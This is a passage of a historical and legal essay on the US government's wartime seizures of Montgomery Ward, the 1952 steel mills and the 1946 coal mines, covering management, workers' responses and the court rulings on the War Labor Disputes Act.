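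Avery had less control over what happened inside his headquarters after 27 April, but he gained publicity. Newspapers across the country ran the photograph of two soldiers carrying the elderly Avery on their front pages, and much of the public took his side. Investors do not seem to have panicked. The Henderson Daily Dispatch's market report noted that Ward's shares were holding up, partly because traders expected the dispute to end soon. The steel presidents had no comparably dramatic picture, because their mills were taken over with a telegram and a flag.

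### Advantages and costs for the officials

Biddle had soldiers carry Avery out, but he wanted the company's staff to help run the business, and removing their chairman by force was a poor way to win them over. It also turned a dispute about a union contract into an argument about the government's use of force.

Byron got most of what Biddle had wanted without touching Avery. His officers found the records, and there was little for photographers to capture. But Byron had to work next door to Avery, who could consult his lawyers and speak to reporters all day. This was inconvenient but not a serious threat, at least as long as Byron could run the business without him. Byron also had an advantage over Taylor, since officials could learn from the mistake made in April.

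Sawyer's method took the least effort and disrupted operations the least. The companies had already begun cooling their furnaces for the strike, but the managers who knew how to run the mills were still there when the union called it off. Watson had warned that many of Sawyer's agents would have no experience of steelmaking and might damage the plants. If the presidents had refused the telegram's instructions, as Avery refused Biddle's, Sawyer would have had to find people overnight to run 74 companies.

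## Running a seized company without its managers' help

The government twice had to run Montgomery Ward while its executives refused to work for it. The Commerce Department tried for two weeks in the spring of 1944, and the army for almost ten months starting that December. The army kept the stores open, but it spent more than it took in and did not put most of the War Labor Board's orders into effect until the autumn of 1945. The steel executives stayed at work when the government seized the mills in 1952, and the government changed almost nothing.

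Fairchild and Grossman (1959) give the army's account of the second seizure in *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official history written mainly from the viewpoint of senior War Department officials. They drew on a manuscript by John Ohly, who had worked in the army's labour branch during the war. It was later published as *Industrialists in Olive Drab*.

### What an official needs to run a business

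A seizure order lets an official do almost anything the owner could do. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9443* (American Presidency Project) covered Hummer, one of Ward's three factories. It let the Secretary of War use the company's property and contractual rights, keep or hire anyone he liked, and make and sell the factory's products.

To use these rights, an official must know a good deal about the company. He needs the books to find out which suppliers to pay and which customers owe money. He needs payroll records to pay people correctly, and at Ward's he also needed them to calculate the wage increases and back pay the Board had ordered. He must control incoming cash and have authority to spend it. A retailer also needs buyers who know what will sell and where to get it, and a way for headquarters to send instructions to the shops.

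Ward's was especially hard to run in pieces because its executives managed the whole business from Chicago, as Judge Sullivan noted in his 1945 ruling. When the army took over stores and warehouses in six other cities, General Byron explained that he also had to occupy the main offices because the staff there did part of the work for those properties. Seizing a store in Denver gave the army the building, the goods and the clerks, but some of the people who helped run the store worked in Chicago and reported to Avery.

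### Two weeks in the spring of 1944

According to Waxman and Weitzman, Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone after soldiers removed him from the building in April. Roosevelt had ordered the seizure of properties only in Chicago, so the managers of hundreds of shops elsewhere still worked for Avery and had no reason to ignore his calls.

The Commerce Department did not have to cope with this for long, because the government returned the properties as soon as the union won its election. Fairchild and Grossman call this withdrawal hasty and say that the department had handled the seizure "with less than complete success". They were writing for the army, which had wanted Commerce to do the job, but their judgment seems right, since Ward's still had no contract with the union.

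Avery's resistance in April helped put a more capable agency, the army, in charge of the second seizure. In December the War Department again objected to taking over a mail-order business. Its officials argued that soldiers had no place in civilian commerce, that the army would lose public confidence, and that the job would divert troops when the fighting needed them. Roosevelt's administration gave the army the job anyway, on the ground that no other department could do it after Commerce had failed.

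### The Hummer factory

By then the army had been running one of Ward's factories for seven months. The Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, normally made farm equipment, but during the war it also made carburettors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft. Roosevelt ordered its seizure eleven days after the Commerce Department left Chicago.

Roosevelt instructed the Secretary of War to keep the terms of employment that he found on arrival, but also to observe the Board's directive of 14 April, which Ward's had rejected. These instructions were difficult to combine. According to Fairchild and Grossman, army officers usually handled this problem by first establishing what the existing terms were, and then changing the disputed ones to match the Board's order.

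The order included the usual sixty-day deadline for returning a plant once production had recovered, but the army kept the factory for more than thirteen months. Production may have taken that long to recover, but more probably officials were reluctant to return the plant to a company that would drop the Board's terms.

The Hummer plant was probably easier to run than the shops. It was a single site with its own machinery and a fairly settled range of products, and the army already bought aircraft parts. A shop in Portland or Denver needed a constant supply of different goods, and the army would have had to learn which ones the shop's customers wanted.

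### Byron's officers and Ward's managers

Avery and other executives declined to run the seized properties under Byron's direction, so Byron sent his own staff to each one, including "officers with long experience in the merchandising field". The Bend Bulletin reported on 2 January 1945 that he had told them to handle income and spending, examine the books and payrolls, deal with the unions, and replace anyone who would not follow instructions.

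Ward's defended its refusal in a statement in the same issue of the newspaper, saying it could not "in good citizenship" obey people who had no legal power to command it. Seven years later Sawyer asked the steel presidents to serve as loyal and patriotic citizens, and they agreed to keep working while their lawyers made much the same objection as Ward's.

Withholding the books delayed the army only briefly, because they were in offices that Byron already controlled. The army also had its own switchboard, so it did not depend on the company's telephone lines. Fairchild and Grossman list seizing the records among the tasks that Avery's attitude made necessary, but they describe no lasting harm from the lack of cooperation.

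The managers' refusal to work was a more serious problem. The army discharged store managers and top supervisors and had to replace them. Some supervisors agreed to work for the army. Fairchild and Grossman mention the rules that officers set for these employees, and say that the army constantly had to check that people were following its instructions. A supervisor who stayed on might want to help, or might only want to keep his job until Avery returned.

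Helping the army could also be risky for managers. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, Avery purged those who had worked with the government once he got the company back. This is plausible, but the blog is not entirely reliable about the occupation. It also says that the army barred Avery from running any of the company's affairs, but Byron let Ward's officials use the headquarters to run more than 850 stores, mail-order houses and plants that he had not seized.

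Avery was therefore less idle than TIME had suggested. He had lost control of the seized properties but could still direct the rest of the company from his desk. This spared Byron from running a national chain, but it left two managements with opposite aims using the same offices. The company also kept earning money from most of its stores whether or not its executives helped the army.

Byron tried to frighten those who refused. He reported them to the Justice Department and asked for an FBI investigation, and the government's lawsuit named sixteen Ward's officers. He also said he had given instructions aimed at changing the draft status of any employee he replaced for disobedience. Under a policy adopted that December, draft boards were to call up men under 38 who did not have essential jobs. This might have worried a younger store manager, though not Avery, who was about seventy.

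The draft was an awkward tool for the army. Fairchild and Grossman report that the War Department had accepted the new policy with little enthusiasm and that one of its officers objected to treating military service as a punishment. Many of the men drafted under the policy were physically unfit to serve. Byron's warning may have persuaded some managers to cooperate, but the army still had to dismiss others.

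The army also had to seize places that had no labour dispute, because the stores could not operate without them. Byron took the two extra Detroit warehouses for this reason, on the advice of his officers there, and warned that he would take other Ward's properties in the cities covered by Roosevelt's order if necessary. If the managers had cooperated, the army could presumably have asked them to keep supplying the stores from warehouses the company still held.

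The occupation needed few soldiers. *Experiment Querulous*, TIME's report on the return of the properties in October 1945, counted 75 officers, 50 enlisted personnel and 15 civilians. The War Department's fear of diverting troops from combat was therefore somewhat exaggerated. But these 140 people could replace a few uncooperative managers only because most of Ward's ordinary employees kept serving customers and packing parcels.

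### Putting the Board's orders into effect

The army had more to do than keep the shops open. In November 1943 it had seized a group of leather tanneries in Salem, Massachusetts, after a strike. Ohly wrote in a frank memorandum that the government wanted to enforce the ban on strikes and the Board's orders, and did not care about the tanneries' output as such. Fairchild and Grossman see the same motive behind the December seizure of Ward's. By that standard, Byron could keep sales up and still fail if he did not enforce the Board's orders.

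The company's refusal to cooperate did real damage here. Since the Board could not enforce its orders, it usually wrote them in general terms and expected employers and unions to settle the details. When an employer refused, army officers had to decide how a vague order applied to particular jobs. Sometimes conditions at a plant had changed since the order, and the officers had to ask the Board for further instructions.

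At Ward's, the army sought outside rulings even on small matters. The company had banned all union activity on its premises and would not let the unions use bulletin boards. The unions argued that this broke the Wagner Act, the 1935 law that protected workers' right to organize. Army officers asked the National Labor Relations Board, which administered the law, to decide the question, and they promptly applied its ruling.

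The unions also wanted to know what individual employees earned so that they could challenge unfair differences in pay. Ward's had always refused to tell them. The army consulted three agencies:

- The National Labor Relations Board replied that the Wagner Act did not require an employer to give out this information.
- The Justice Department said that giving it out would not change the terms of employment, which the army had to preserve.
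- The War Labor Board considered it good practice.

The army then gave the unions the figures. A willing personnel manager could have done so in an afternoon.

A union in the CIO, one of the two main union federations, asked for changes to nearly all the basic terms of employment at some stores. The army declined to decide and told unions with such requests to apply to the War Labor Board. This kept the army fairly neutral, and the occupation ended before anyone had to decide.

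The government's lawsuit delayed the main orders even longer. While it was pending, the army did little about maintenance of membership for fear of prejudicing the case. Judge Sullivan then ruled against the government but left the existing situation in place during the appeal, which blocked any progress on a union contract. The army could not go ahead until the court of appeals reversed him in June 1945.

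Even then, officials were unsure what they could do with the company's revenues, and Fairchild and Grossman say this made progress almost as difficult as before. When the war ended, the War Department wanted to leave at once. The Labor Department and the Attorney General objected, so the army stayed until 18 October. By then it had put most of the union demands into effect, including maintenance of membership and the check-off, under which an employer deducts union dues from wages.

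Avery cancelled both union rules as soon as he got the properties back. A War Department official told TIME that Avery would have done the same if the army had stayed "until the Second Coming", and complained that the army had accomplished nothing. The official was right about the union rules but overlooked the wage increases, which Avery let employees keep. The army could apply the rules without Avery's consent, but they would last only as long as it stayed, unless he signed a contract or a court required him to obey.

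### How the army paid its way

The army ran the seized stores on their own revenue and covered the shortfall with government money. By October 1945 it had paid out $1,200,000 more than it had collected. It had also spent $450,000 on the occupation itself, mostly on salaries and living costs for its staff.

The stores may not have lost the whole $1,200,000. Some of the missing money had presumably gone into the large stock of goods that the army had bought for Christmas, which Ward's could now sell. Ward's was pleased with the goods and gave the army a cheque for $719,320.

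The company kept back the other $480,680 as compensation for lost goodwill, extra record-keeping and higher wages. It claimed for record-keeping although its officials had refused to hand over the records. One of them undermined the claim for goodwill by telling TIME that he doubted anyone had started or stopped shopping at Ward's because of the army. The company did not intend to pay the $450,000 either, so if it succeeded, the government would lose about $930,000.

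TIME judged that the army had run the stores well but had little chance of breaking even, because it held only ten of the company's 640 retail stores. The army had to pay for its own administration in Chicago, while most of the stores that might have helped cover that cost were still earning money for Ward's.

The lack of profit mattered most for the back pay, which the army had hoped to cover from the stores' earnings but never made enough to do so. TIME put the disputed amount at $800,000, while Preis (1945), a left-wing labour columnist, had given $1,342,000 in June. The lower figure may be what remained unpaid in October. TIME had earlier reported that the Board's orders would give about $500,000 to 2,200 employees in Detroit alone.

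Ward's could have afforded the back pay. Preis reported that the company announced an after-tax profit of $4,767,955 for the first quarter of 1945, 44 per cent more than a year earlier, and that a few days later its lawyers were warning of "irreparable injury" if it had to hand over the money. Preis despised Avery, but even his higher figure for the back pay was less than a third of that quarter's profit. The occupation had evidently not crippled the company.

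### Replacing managers who refused

In two earlier cases, the army found people from outside the government to replace uncooperative managers. In October 1941 it seized Air Associates, an aircraft-parts company whose managers had repeatedly challenged the union's right to represent the workers. The War Department persuaded the company's reluctant board of directors to appoint new managers. The board had reason to agree because the company was short of money and the army and navy were helping it with advance payments on their contracts.

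The new president was willing to meet the union, though he liked its demands no more than his predecessor had. They signed a contract on 26 December, and the War Department returned the company three days later. Within three months production had again fallen behind schedule. It improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942, apparently because they knew how to make aircraft parts, though they may have been bad at dealing with unions.

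This method would not have worked at S. A. Woods, the Boston machinery and munitions company that the army seized in August 1942. Its president and vice-president held a controlling interest, so nobody could outvote them. After failing to win their cooperation, the War Department hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants. Murray agreed to sign a union contract on the Board's terms.

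Hiring another company solved the management problem but made it hard for the army to leave. The army eventually no longer needed the shells that Woods made and could get them more cheaply elsewhere. But the lumber industry still needed the company's woodworking machinery, and Murray was reluctant to keep making it without the more profitable shell orders. The War Department therefore kept buying the shells. It returned the plants only at the end of August 1945, three years after seizing them.

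The army never again hired an outside company to run a seized business. At Ward's it relied on officers who had worked in retailing, and they seem to have managed the shops competently. Avery's sitting at his desk mainly embarrassed the government, and the hidden books were a brief nuisance. His refusal to settle terms with the unions did the government more harm, because no officer could sign an agreement that would bind the company after the army left.

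### The steel executives stay at work

The arrangement in the steel mills was closer to the usual one. Fairchild and Grossman say that in most wartime seizures the company cooperated and ran the plant as the army's agent. The army then had to divide responsibilities between itself and the company. In the tense first days, it often required managers to get approval before punishing workers severely, because some managers were eager to use the government's authority against workers who had gone on strike.

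Sawyer likewise did not need officers who understood steelmaking, because he had appointed the companies' presidents as operating managers. For eight weeks in 1952, they ran the mills with their own staff, accounts and suppliers. This arrangement protected the companies, but also made it easy for Sawyer to hold the mills for as long as the courts allowed.

The executives and the government still disagreed about wages. Sawyer planned to use his power over the terms of employment to raise pay. The company presidents, whom he had appointed as operating managers, might then have had to carry out the wage board terms they had rejected.

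Sawyer never put the raise into effect. On 3 May 1952 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and let the government keep the mills in the meantime, but forbade Sawyer to change the terms of employment unless the companies and the union both consented. The steel presidents therefore never had to choose between paying the higher wages and refusing to follow the government's instructions, as Ward's managers had.

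## What the workers did

At Montgomery Ward and in the steel mills, union members worked for the government because they expected it to give them terms their employers had refused. Ward's strikers in Chicago went back to work when Roosevelt asked them to, and those in Detroit left the picket line waving flags when the army arrived. The steelworkers called off a strike when Truman took the mills, then walked out each time a court ruled against him. The government seized the coal mines in 1946, but many miners would not work until it agreed to a contract.

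### The Chicago strike, April 1944

The strike that began at Ward's on 12 April hurt the company partly because other unions helped. TIME reported that teamsters from a rival federation, the AFL, refused to collect or deliver goods. The Post Office withdrew 30 clerks who normally handled Ward's outgoing orders, because they had nothing to do. Without deliveries, a mail-order house could do little business even if many of its staff came to work. Evans reports that union locals in Chicago war plants also voted to support the strikers, which probably worried the government more than a shortage of catalogue goods.

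Some of Ward's employees kept working, and strikers jeered at them as they crossed the picket line. Even by the union's count, about 1,000 of the 5,500 eligible workers had not joined the strike.

The strike ended before the seizure, according to the accounts Roosevelt and Humphrey gave in May. Evans dated it from 12 to 24 April, the day before the seizure order. The American Heritage Center says the workers returned after the union election in May, which is probably a mistake.

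The strikers had already gone back to work at Roosevelt's request by the time soldiers carried Avery out. When Ward's refused to keep to the old contract, Roosevelt could either seize the property or let down several thousand people who had just done what he asked and would then have had a good reason to strike again.

### How many employees wanted the union

The union won the election of 9 May by 2,440 votes to 1,593, according to a newspaper headline transcribed in *America at war! (1941–)*, an online collection of wartime news. That was about 60 per cent of the vote, down from about 75 per cent in 1942 if Lawyers, Guns & Money is right that the union won by three to one that year.

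Avery was therefore wrong that the union had lost its majority, but he was right that many of his employees did not want it. The union had claimed that 4,500 people were on strike, but only 2,440 voted for it a few weeks later. Some strikers may have stayed away from the vote or changed their minds, or the union may have exaggerated the number of strikers.

The union's membership figures were not very informative either. According to Humphrey, the union said it had collected 10,000 membership cards in a year, although only 4,000 workers were eligible to join. Ward's must have had very high staff turnover. The cards showed that the union was good at signing up new employees, but many who signed had presumably left by the time of the vote.

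An election in the winter might have settled the question without a strike, but the National Labor Relations Board's rules did not let employers like Ward's petition for one. The newspaper columnist Perkins wrote in *Election 1944* that some people blamed this rule for the seizure, though others admitted that Avery might have found another way to attack the government's policies. Wayne Morse, who had threatened Ward's with government force in 1942, was by then running for the Senate and criticizing the rule. The union complained that even the vote in May was too soon, perhaps because it had been without a contract since December and wanted time to win back support.

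The headline also described someone, presumably the union, as angry that the troops had left. The workers had voted for a union and now had to bargain with Avery again. The newspaper reported the same day that labour leaders were warning of another strike.

### The Detroit pickets, December 1944

In December the workers' grievance was largely about wages. The Charlotte Labor Journal (1945) printed a statement by William Davis, the War Labor Board's chairman, listing the places where Ward's had refused to pay wage increases the Board had ordered. They included Detroit, Denver, Portland, St. Paul, Jamaica in New York, San Rafael in California and two departments in Chicago.

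TIME reported $500,000 in unpaid wages in Detroit, or about $227 per employee. The Board's orders would raise pay there from 39 to 46 cents an hour, according to *Roosevelt's "Seizure" Order Halts Spreading Ward Strikes* (Preis, 1945), an article in the left-wing weekly The Militant. At the new rate, $227 was about twelve weeks' full-time pay.

The Detroit strikers picketed for 19 days. During that time, gangs broke into Ward's stores three times, overturned counters, trampled goods and smashed fixtures. TIME called the gangs vandals and did not say whether they were strikers. The strike spread to Chicago and Kansas City, and unions in Detroit threatened a "labor holiday", in which workers across the city would stay away from their jobs.

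The auto workers' union was about to hold a referendum on the wartime promise not to strike. Preis reported that Davis said he advised a seizure mainly because this promise was in danger. In a statement published by the American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join the strike, and accused Ward's of a strike "by employers against their Government".

When the army took over, union members gladly left the picket line and marched away with American flags. At the Denver store, a clerk named Vera Jean Perkins played "The Army Made a Man Out of Me" three times over the loudspeakers until someone ordered her to stop. The strikers clearly thought they had won. They kept their pay rises after the army left, but in October 1945 TIME found the union furious at losing maintenance of membership and ready to strike again.

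### Did the seizures break the strikes?

Preis thought that the workers were celebrating too early. He believed Roosevelt had broken both strikes, because a seizure took away the workers' best weapon without forcing Avery to sign a contract. He predicted that the Detroit employees would get only the smaller part of what the Board had ordered. He argued that the raise to 46 cents was no great victory, since the strike had already made Avery agree to it, and that the employees were unlikely to get their back pay, because Roosevelt had allowed the army to pay wages only out of current revenue.

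He was mostly right about what would happen. The army never earned enough to cover the back pay, and it left without a signed contract. He was less convincing about the raise. Davis said that Ward's had still not paid the increases, so the strike may have won a promise from Avery, but the army paid the money. It is also not obvious that the strikers could have done better alone, because Ward's had hundreds of other stores still earning money and Avery had already held out against the Board for more than a year.

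Preis also argued that officials treated workers much more harshly than they treated Avery. In June 1941 Roosevelt had sent the army to the North American Aviation plant in California, where, according to Preis, soldiers drove strikers back to work with bayonets. Roosevelt had also taken over the coal mines and the railways because of strikes or threatened strikes. Preis (1945) claimed in *Government Uses Ward Case to Aid Anti-Strike Power* that even the lawsuit against Ward's was an attempt to strengthen the government's power to break strikes.

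Preis was a partisan writer, but he was right that workers could not count on a seizure to help them. The seizure at Ward's helped employees because the Board had already decided in their favour. At North American Aviation, the government only wanted the strikers back at work, and it used the army against them.

### The law on strikes in a seized plant

The War Labor Disputes Act (U.S. Congress, 1943) made it a crime to encourage or conspire with others to interrupt work at a plant in the government's possession. It was also a crime to direct a strike at such a plant or pay benefits to the strikers. The penalty was a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Individual workers did not break this law merely by stopping work or refusing to continue.

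These rules applied to "any person", so they covered managers as well as union leaders. A Ward's executive could refuse to work for General Byron, but if he urged the staff to stop work, he risked prosecution.

A federal court considered the exception for individuals in 1946, when the France Packing Company sued employees over a stoppage at a plant that the government had not seized. The court held that the Act left an employee free to quit for any reason, even in a seized plant. The judge reasoned in *France Packing Co. v. Dailey* that it would therefore be odd to read the Act as tying people to their jobs in a private plant. According to the appeal ruling in the same case, the lower court also relied on the Constitution's protection against involuntary servitude. The appeal ruling also expresses doubt about whether it should matter that a worker left as part of a strike.

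In theory, then, every employee of a seized plant could stop work on the same morning without committing a crime, as long as nobody had arranged it. But a large strike needs leaders and money, and Congress had made it a crime to lead or fund a strike at a seized plant.

The Act treated strikes at privately run war plants more leniently. A union there had to give thirty days' notice, after which the government held a secret ballot on whether employees would "permit" the interruption. This procedure no longer applied once the government took possession. Critics quoted by the National WWII Museum complained that it encouraged strikes by setting out how to call one.

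In return, Congress let a majority of the workers in a seized plant, or their representatives, ask the War Labor Board to change the terms of employment, which otherwise stayed as they were. The agency running the plant could also ask, but the Act did not mention the owner. If the Board ordered a change and the president approved it, the agency had to carry it out. A union that expected the Board to be sympathetic could therefore do better under a seizure than by bargaining with a hostile employer, at least until the owner got the plant back.

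### The steelworkers, April to July 1952

The steelworkers had a similar reason to prefer government control, since Sawyer intended to raise their pay once he took over the mills. Philip Murray, the union's president, called off the strike planned for 9 April within hours of Truman's order. His members lost nothing by waiting, as long as the government kept the mills and gave them the raise.

On 29 April Judge David Pine ruled that the seizure was illegal. The steelworkers began walking out within hours because they did not want to work for the companies on the old terms. The court of appeals suspended Pine's ruling the next day, so the government kept control of the mills. Truman asked the strikers to return to work, and on 2 May Murray told them to do so.

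The next day, Murray and the heads of the steel companies were negotiating at the White House when they learned that the Supreme Court had forbidden Sawyer to change wages without both sides' consent. The talks soon collapsed. The companies no longer had to fear that Sawyer would impose a raise, so they had less reason to offer one.

The order also removed the steelworkers' main reason for working under the seizure, but they stayed on the job for another month. Murray may have thought that Truman would win and that Sawyer could then raise pay. A strike would have embarrassed the president while his lawyers were telling the Court that the seizure was keeping steel flowing to the troops. When the Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, more than half a million steelworkers walked out and stayed out for 53 days.

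By 1952, organizing a strike in a seized plant no longer carried criminal penalties under the War Labor Disputes Act. The Act had expired at the end of June 1947, according to *Act June 25, 1943, ch. 144, 57 Stat. 163*, Chan Robles' online copy of the code. Truman could still have sought a Taft-Hartley injunction against the strike, but he did not.

### The coal miners of 1946

Many soft-coal miners refused to work on their old terms after the government seized the mines in May 1946, even though the War Labor Disputes Act was still in force. They had been in a dispute with the mine owners since the spring, and they returned only when the Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, signed a contract with their leader, John L. Lewis, that gave them higher pay and a welfare fund. In the autumn Lewis wanted better terms, but Krug would not reopen the contract. Lewis then declared it over, and the miners,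 who by custom did not work without a contract, stopped again in November. Judge Goldsborough, who had earlier heard Ward's suit against the War Labor Board, had ordered Lewis to withdraw the declaration. He fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000 for contempt of court. Lewis sent the miners back in December. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the finding of contempt but reduced the union's fine to $700,000, on condition that the union obeyed the order.

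The miners respected the government as an employer no more than they respected the mine owners. They worked for Krug while they liked his terms, and when they no longer did, a judge had to impose an enormous fine to get them back. Ward's employees and the steelworkers were easier to keep at work because the government had already taken their side on pay. A seizure keeps people at work without force if they expect to gain more from the government than from a strike, and the steelworkers' patience in May 1952 suggests that workers will wait some weeks for that gain. If they expect nothing, as might be true of AI researchers who have no quarrel with their laboratory, the official in charge has to rely on orders and penalties, though even the Act of 1943 let any individual quit.

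## Montgomery Ward in court

A company that considers a seizure illegal can ask a judge to end it. A maker of radio tubes tried this in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), suing the army colonel who had taken over its plants, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky upheld the seizure. Montgomery Ward never had to bring such a suit, because the government went to court first, in April 1944 and again in December. The company won before one judge and lost on appeal, and the army kept the stores after both rulings.

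### Why the government sued

In April, after Avery refused to recognize the seizure, the government asked a Chicago court to forbid the company to interfere. According to the American Heritage Center, the judge was still deliberating when the union election took place on 9 May. Roosevelt told reporters that day that the election would end the case whichever side won. The government returned the property the same day, and the court dismissed the suit.

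In December the government filed its complaint the day the army moved in. It asked Judge Sullivan to declare its possession lawful and to forbid the company and sixteen of its officers, by injunction, from interfering. The War Labor Disputes Act already made some kinds of interference a crime, but a prosecutor would have had to show that the Act covered a retailer, which Ward's denied. With an injunction, the government could have asked the judge to punish a disobedient officer for contempt, as another judge later punished John L. Lewis.

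Hugh Cox, who argued the government's case, tried to keep the labour dispute out of it. Preis quotes him as saying, "we are not here to assist labor or to vindicate the War Labor Board". This was a sensible answer to the company's complaint that Roosevelt was enforcing orders that were only advisory. But Cox also defended the Board, saying that the company threatened its whole structure.

The suit gave Avery a chance at the court test he wanted. His company's separate suit over the Board's orders had not provided one. In *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. National War Labor Board*, Goldsborough (1944) said he had not needed to consider the president's right to seize.

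### What section 3 allowed

Section 3 of the Act let the president take "any plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles that the war effort might require or that might be useful to it. He first had to investigate, and then proclaim three findings:

- A strike or other labour disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation.
- The interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort.
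- The government needed to take over the plant to keep it running in the interest of the war effort.

Congress wrote section 3 as an amendment to the 1940 draft law, one of the statutes that allowed the government to seize a business for refusing a compulsory order. Under section 3, the president no longer needed to show that anyone had placed an order or refused one. Almost any article could be useful to the war effort, so the main question in the case was whether a shop or a mail-order house was equipped for "production".

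Roosevelt's April order had cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" without naming the Act. His December order, which Evans reproduced, named the Act and declared that Ward's properties were equipped for production within its meaning. Roosevelt added that the company distributed goods essential to the war economy. This described its business more accurately, but section 3 doesn't mention distribution.

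The government had also seized the properties that least resembled factories. The Michigan Daily's *U.S. Will Appeal Adverse Montgomery Ward* (1945) lists the seized properties as ten retail stores, three mail-order houses and three warehouses. The December order left out the paint and fencing factories, the company's only factories that the army did not already hold.

Neither Sullivan nor Evans discussed another difficulty. Section 3 seems to require an interruption at the plant the president seizes, but Roosevelt's order described a strike in progress only in Detroit, involving about 1,800 employees. For the other locations, the order relied on the danger that the strike would spread. The stores in Denver and Portland might therefore have fallen outside Section 3 even if shopkeeping counted as production.

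### Biddle's opinion

Attorney General Biddle's opinion of 22 April 1944 had given Roosevelt two legal grounds for the first seizure. According to Waxman and Weitzman, Biddle argued that one division of Ward's made aircraft parts, that the country's farms depended on the company's supplies, and that a long strike in Chicago could set off others nationwide. He concluded that section 3 applied without analysing its wording. He described Ward's as "making or distributing" essential goods, which avoided the question of whether distributing them was enough.

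Biddle's other ground was the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, makes him commander in chief, and obliges him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Biddle thought that in wartime these powers together let a president "take reasonable steps to prevent nation-wide labor disturbances" that seriously threatened the war effort. He reasoned that a modern army needs a stable civilian economy. He considered either ground sufficient on its own.

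If Biddle was right that the Constitution already let the president seize any business whose labour troubles might spread, Roosevelt hardly needed section 3, and Congress would have had little reason to list plants and mines in it or to require findings. Waxman and Weitzman suggest that Biddle may have seen an opportunity to extend presidential power. He may also have doubted that a judge would call a mail-order house a producer. The justices in the 1952 steel case disagreed about how much weight to give his constitutional argument.

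### Judge Sullivan rules for Ward's

The hearings opened on 8 January 1945. No witnesses testified, but both sides submitted sworn statements. They agreed that Sullivan should decide the whole case at once instead of ruling first on a temporary injunction. He issued his decision on 27 January.

Sullivan held that the War Labor Disputes Act was constitutional but did not cover Montgomery Ward. He quoted two dictionaries that defined "production" with terms like creating, yielding and manufacturing, and said he had found none that included distribution. The government cited cases in which courts had read wartime laws broadly. In one, officials had taken land for an electric railway terminal to serve shipyard workers. In another, a tax case, a court had counted a cotton mill's icehouse and workers' housing as production facilities. Sullivan thought these cases might have helped the government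 if Congress had let the president seize anything useful to the war, but it had let him seize only places equipped to produce useful things.

The Act carefully set out the rules on strike notices and ballots, and he found it "inconceivable" that Congress would have left section 3, the Act's most severe provision, to guesswork. He had read the whole legislative history and found no sign that "production" included distribution. He also relied on *Ex parte Endo*, a December 1944 decision in which the Supreme Court freed a Japanese American woman from a wartime detention camp. The justices had said that courts should assume wartime lawmakers meant to restrict citizens no more than their words clearly indicated.

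Sullivan then rejected the constitutional ground. He accepted that a president may take what the armed forces need in a theatre of war, or act elsewhere when the danger is too urgent to wait for Congress. But earlier courts had kept this power narrow. During the Mexican War, a colonel had seized the wagons, mules and goods of a trader following the army, and the Supreme Court had made the colonel pay. Sullivan thought a president could seize a particular railway to move troops, but could not seize every railway as soon as war began. Ward's shops were far from the fighting, and as far as Sullivan knew, the armed forces had enough supplies.

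This part of his ruling is less convincing than his reading of the statute. He cited the government's 1943 seizure of the coal mines as a proper use of emergency power, though the mines were no nearer the front than Ward's. A coal strike would certainly have done more damage, and sooner. But if urgency is the test, a judge has to decide how urgent each strike is, and Sullivan conceded that interrupting the supply of any goods might lead to soldiers' deaths.

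He said he had reached his conclusions "with considerable reluctance". He urged employers and unions to follow the Board's recommendations voluntarily, and said that only Congress could compel them to.

### The army stays

The Michigan Daily reports that after the ruling, so many people wanted to buy Ward's shares that the New York exchange held up trading in them for 25 minutes. The price closed at $52.87, up $2.75. Avery, who was in Arizona, called the ruling "a great day for labor". Samuel Wolchok, the union's president, replied, "Woe to labor if Avery becomes its champion."

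William Davis, the Board's chairman, said its system now depended on either a higher court reversing the ruling or Congress making the Board's orders binding. TIME called the ruling a heavy and unexpected blow to the Board, but "only a first-round decision".

Ward's did not get its property back after the ruling. The government's lawyers planned an immediate appeal, and Sullivan stayed his own judgment the same day. General Byron announced that the army would go on running all sixteen properties, and it did so for almost nine more months. The stay was defensible, because if the army had left and the government had then won on appeal, it would have had to seize the stores again, perhaps after more strikes. But the stay left the company without control of its property during the appeal, even though the only judge to have ruled had found the occupation illegal.

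The government tried to shorten the wait by asking the Supreme Court to take the case before the court of appeals had decided it. On 12 March the justices refused because the request had come too early. In 1952 the Court agreed to skip the same stage in the steel case. If it had done so for Ward's, it could have ruled while the country was still at war and the army still held the stores.

### The court of appeals reverses

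In June 1945 the Seventh Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Sparks dissented in two sentences, saying that Sullivan's opinion fully expressed his views.

Evans, writing for the majority, began with the principle that Congress normally uses a word in the same sense in related laws. He turned to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which regulated wages and hours and defined "produced" as "produced, manufactured, mined, handled, or in any other manner worked on". The Act also treated employees who transported goods as engaged in producing them. The Supreme Court had recently said that "handled" covered every incidental operation in getting goods ready for sale and shipment. Montgomery Ward packed and shipped goods, so by this definition it produced them.

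Evans justified applying this definition to section 3 by pointing out that both laws dealt with employers and employees, and that Congress had told the War Labor Board to follow the 1938 act when it settled disputes. He also thought judges should read wartime laws generously.

Evans said he would have reached the same result without the definition. Congress had written "production" as well as "manufacture", so "production" had to cover something more than manufacturing. It could cover farming, but Evans doubted that a farmer stopped producing when he drove his pigs to the packing plant, or that a driver hired to take them was doing anything different. The Supreme Court had already held that elevator operators in a building and fire fighters at a factory were engaged in production. Evans went further and included children who collected waste paper and people who sold war bonds.

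Evans declined to decide whether Roosevelt could have acted without a statute. The government's lawyers had argued this point even more elaborately than the meaning of "production", and he admitted that he found it "intriguing". To settle it, a court would have to decide where the theatre of war is in a modern war, who judges how great the danger is, and whether anyone can review that judgment. Waxman and Weitzman think Evans hinted at agreement with Biddle by quoting Supreme Court decisions that favoured emergency powers. The quotations are more ambiguous, since one of them begins "emergency does not create power".

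### Which reading of the statute was better?

Evans had a good argument against relying only on a dictionary. One of Sullivan's definitions of "production" was "manufacture", which would make "production" redundant. But the word doesn't have to cover shops like Ward's to have a use, because farms and oil wells produce things without manufacturing or mining them.

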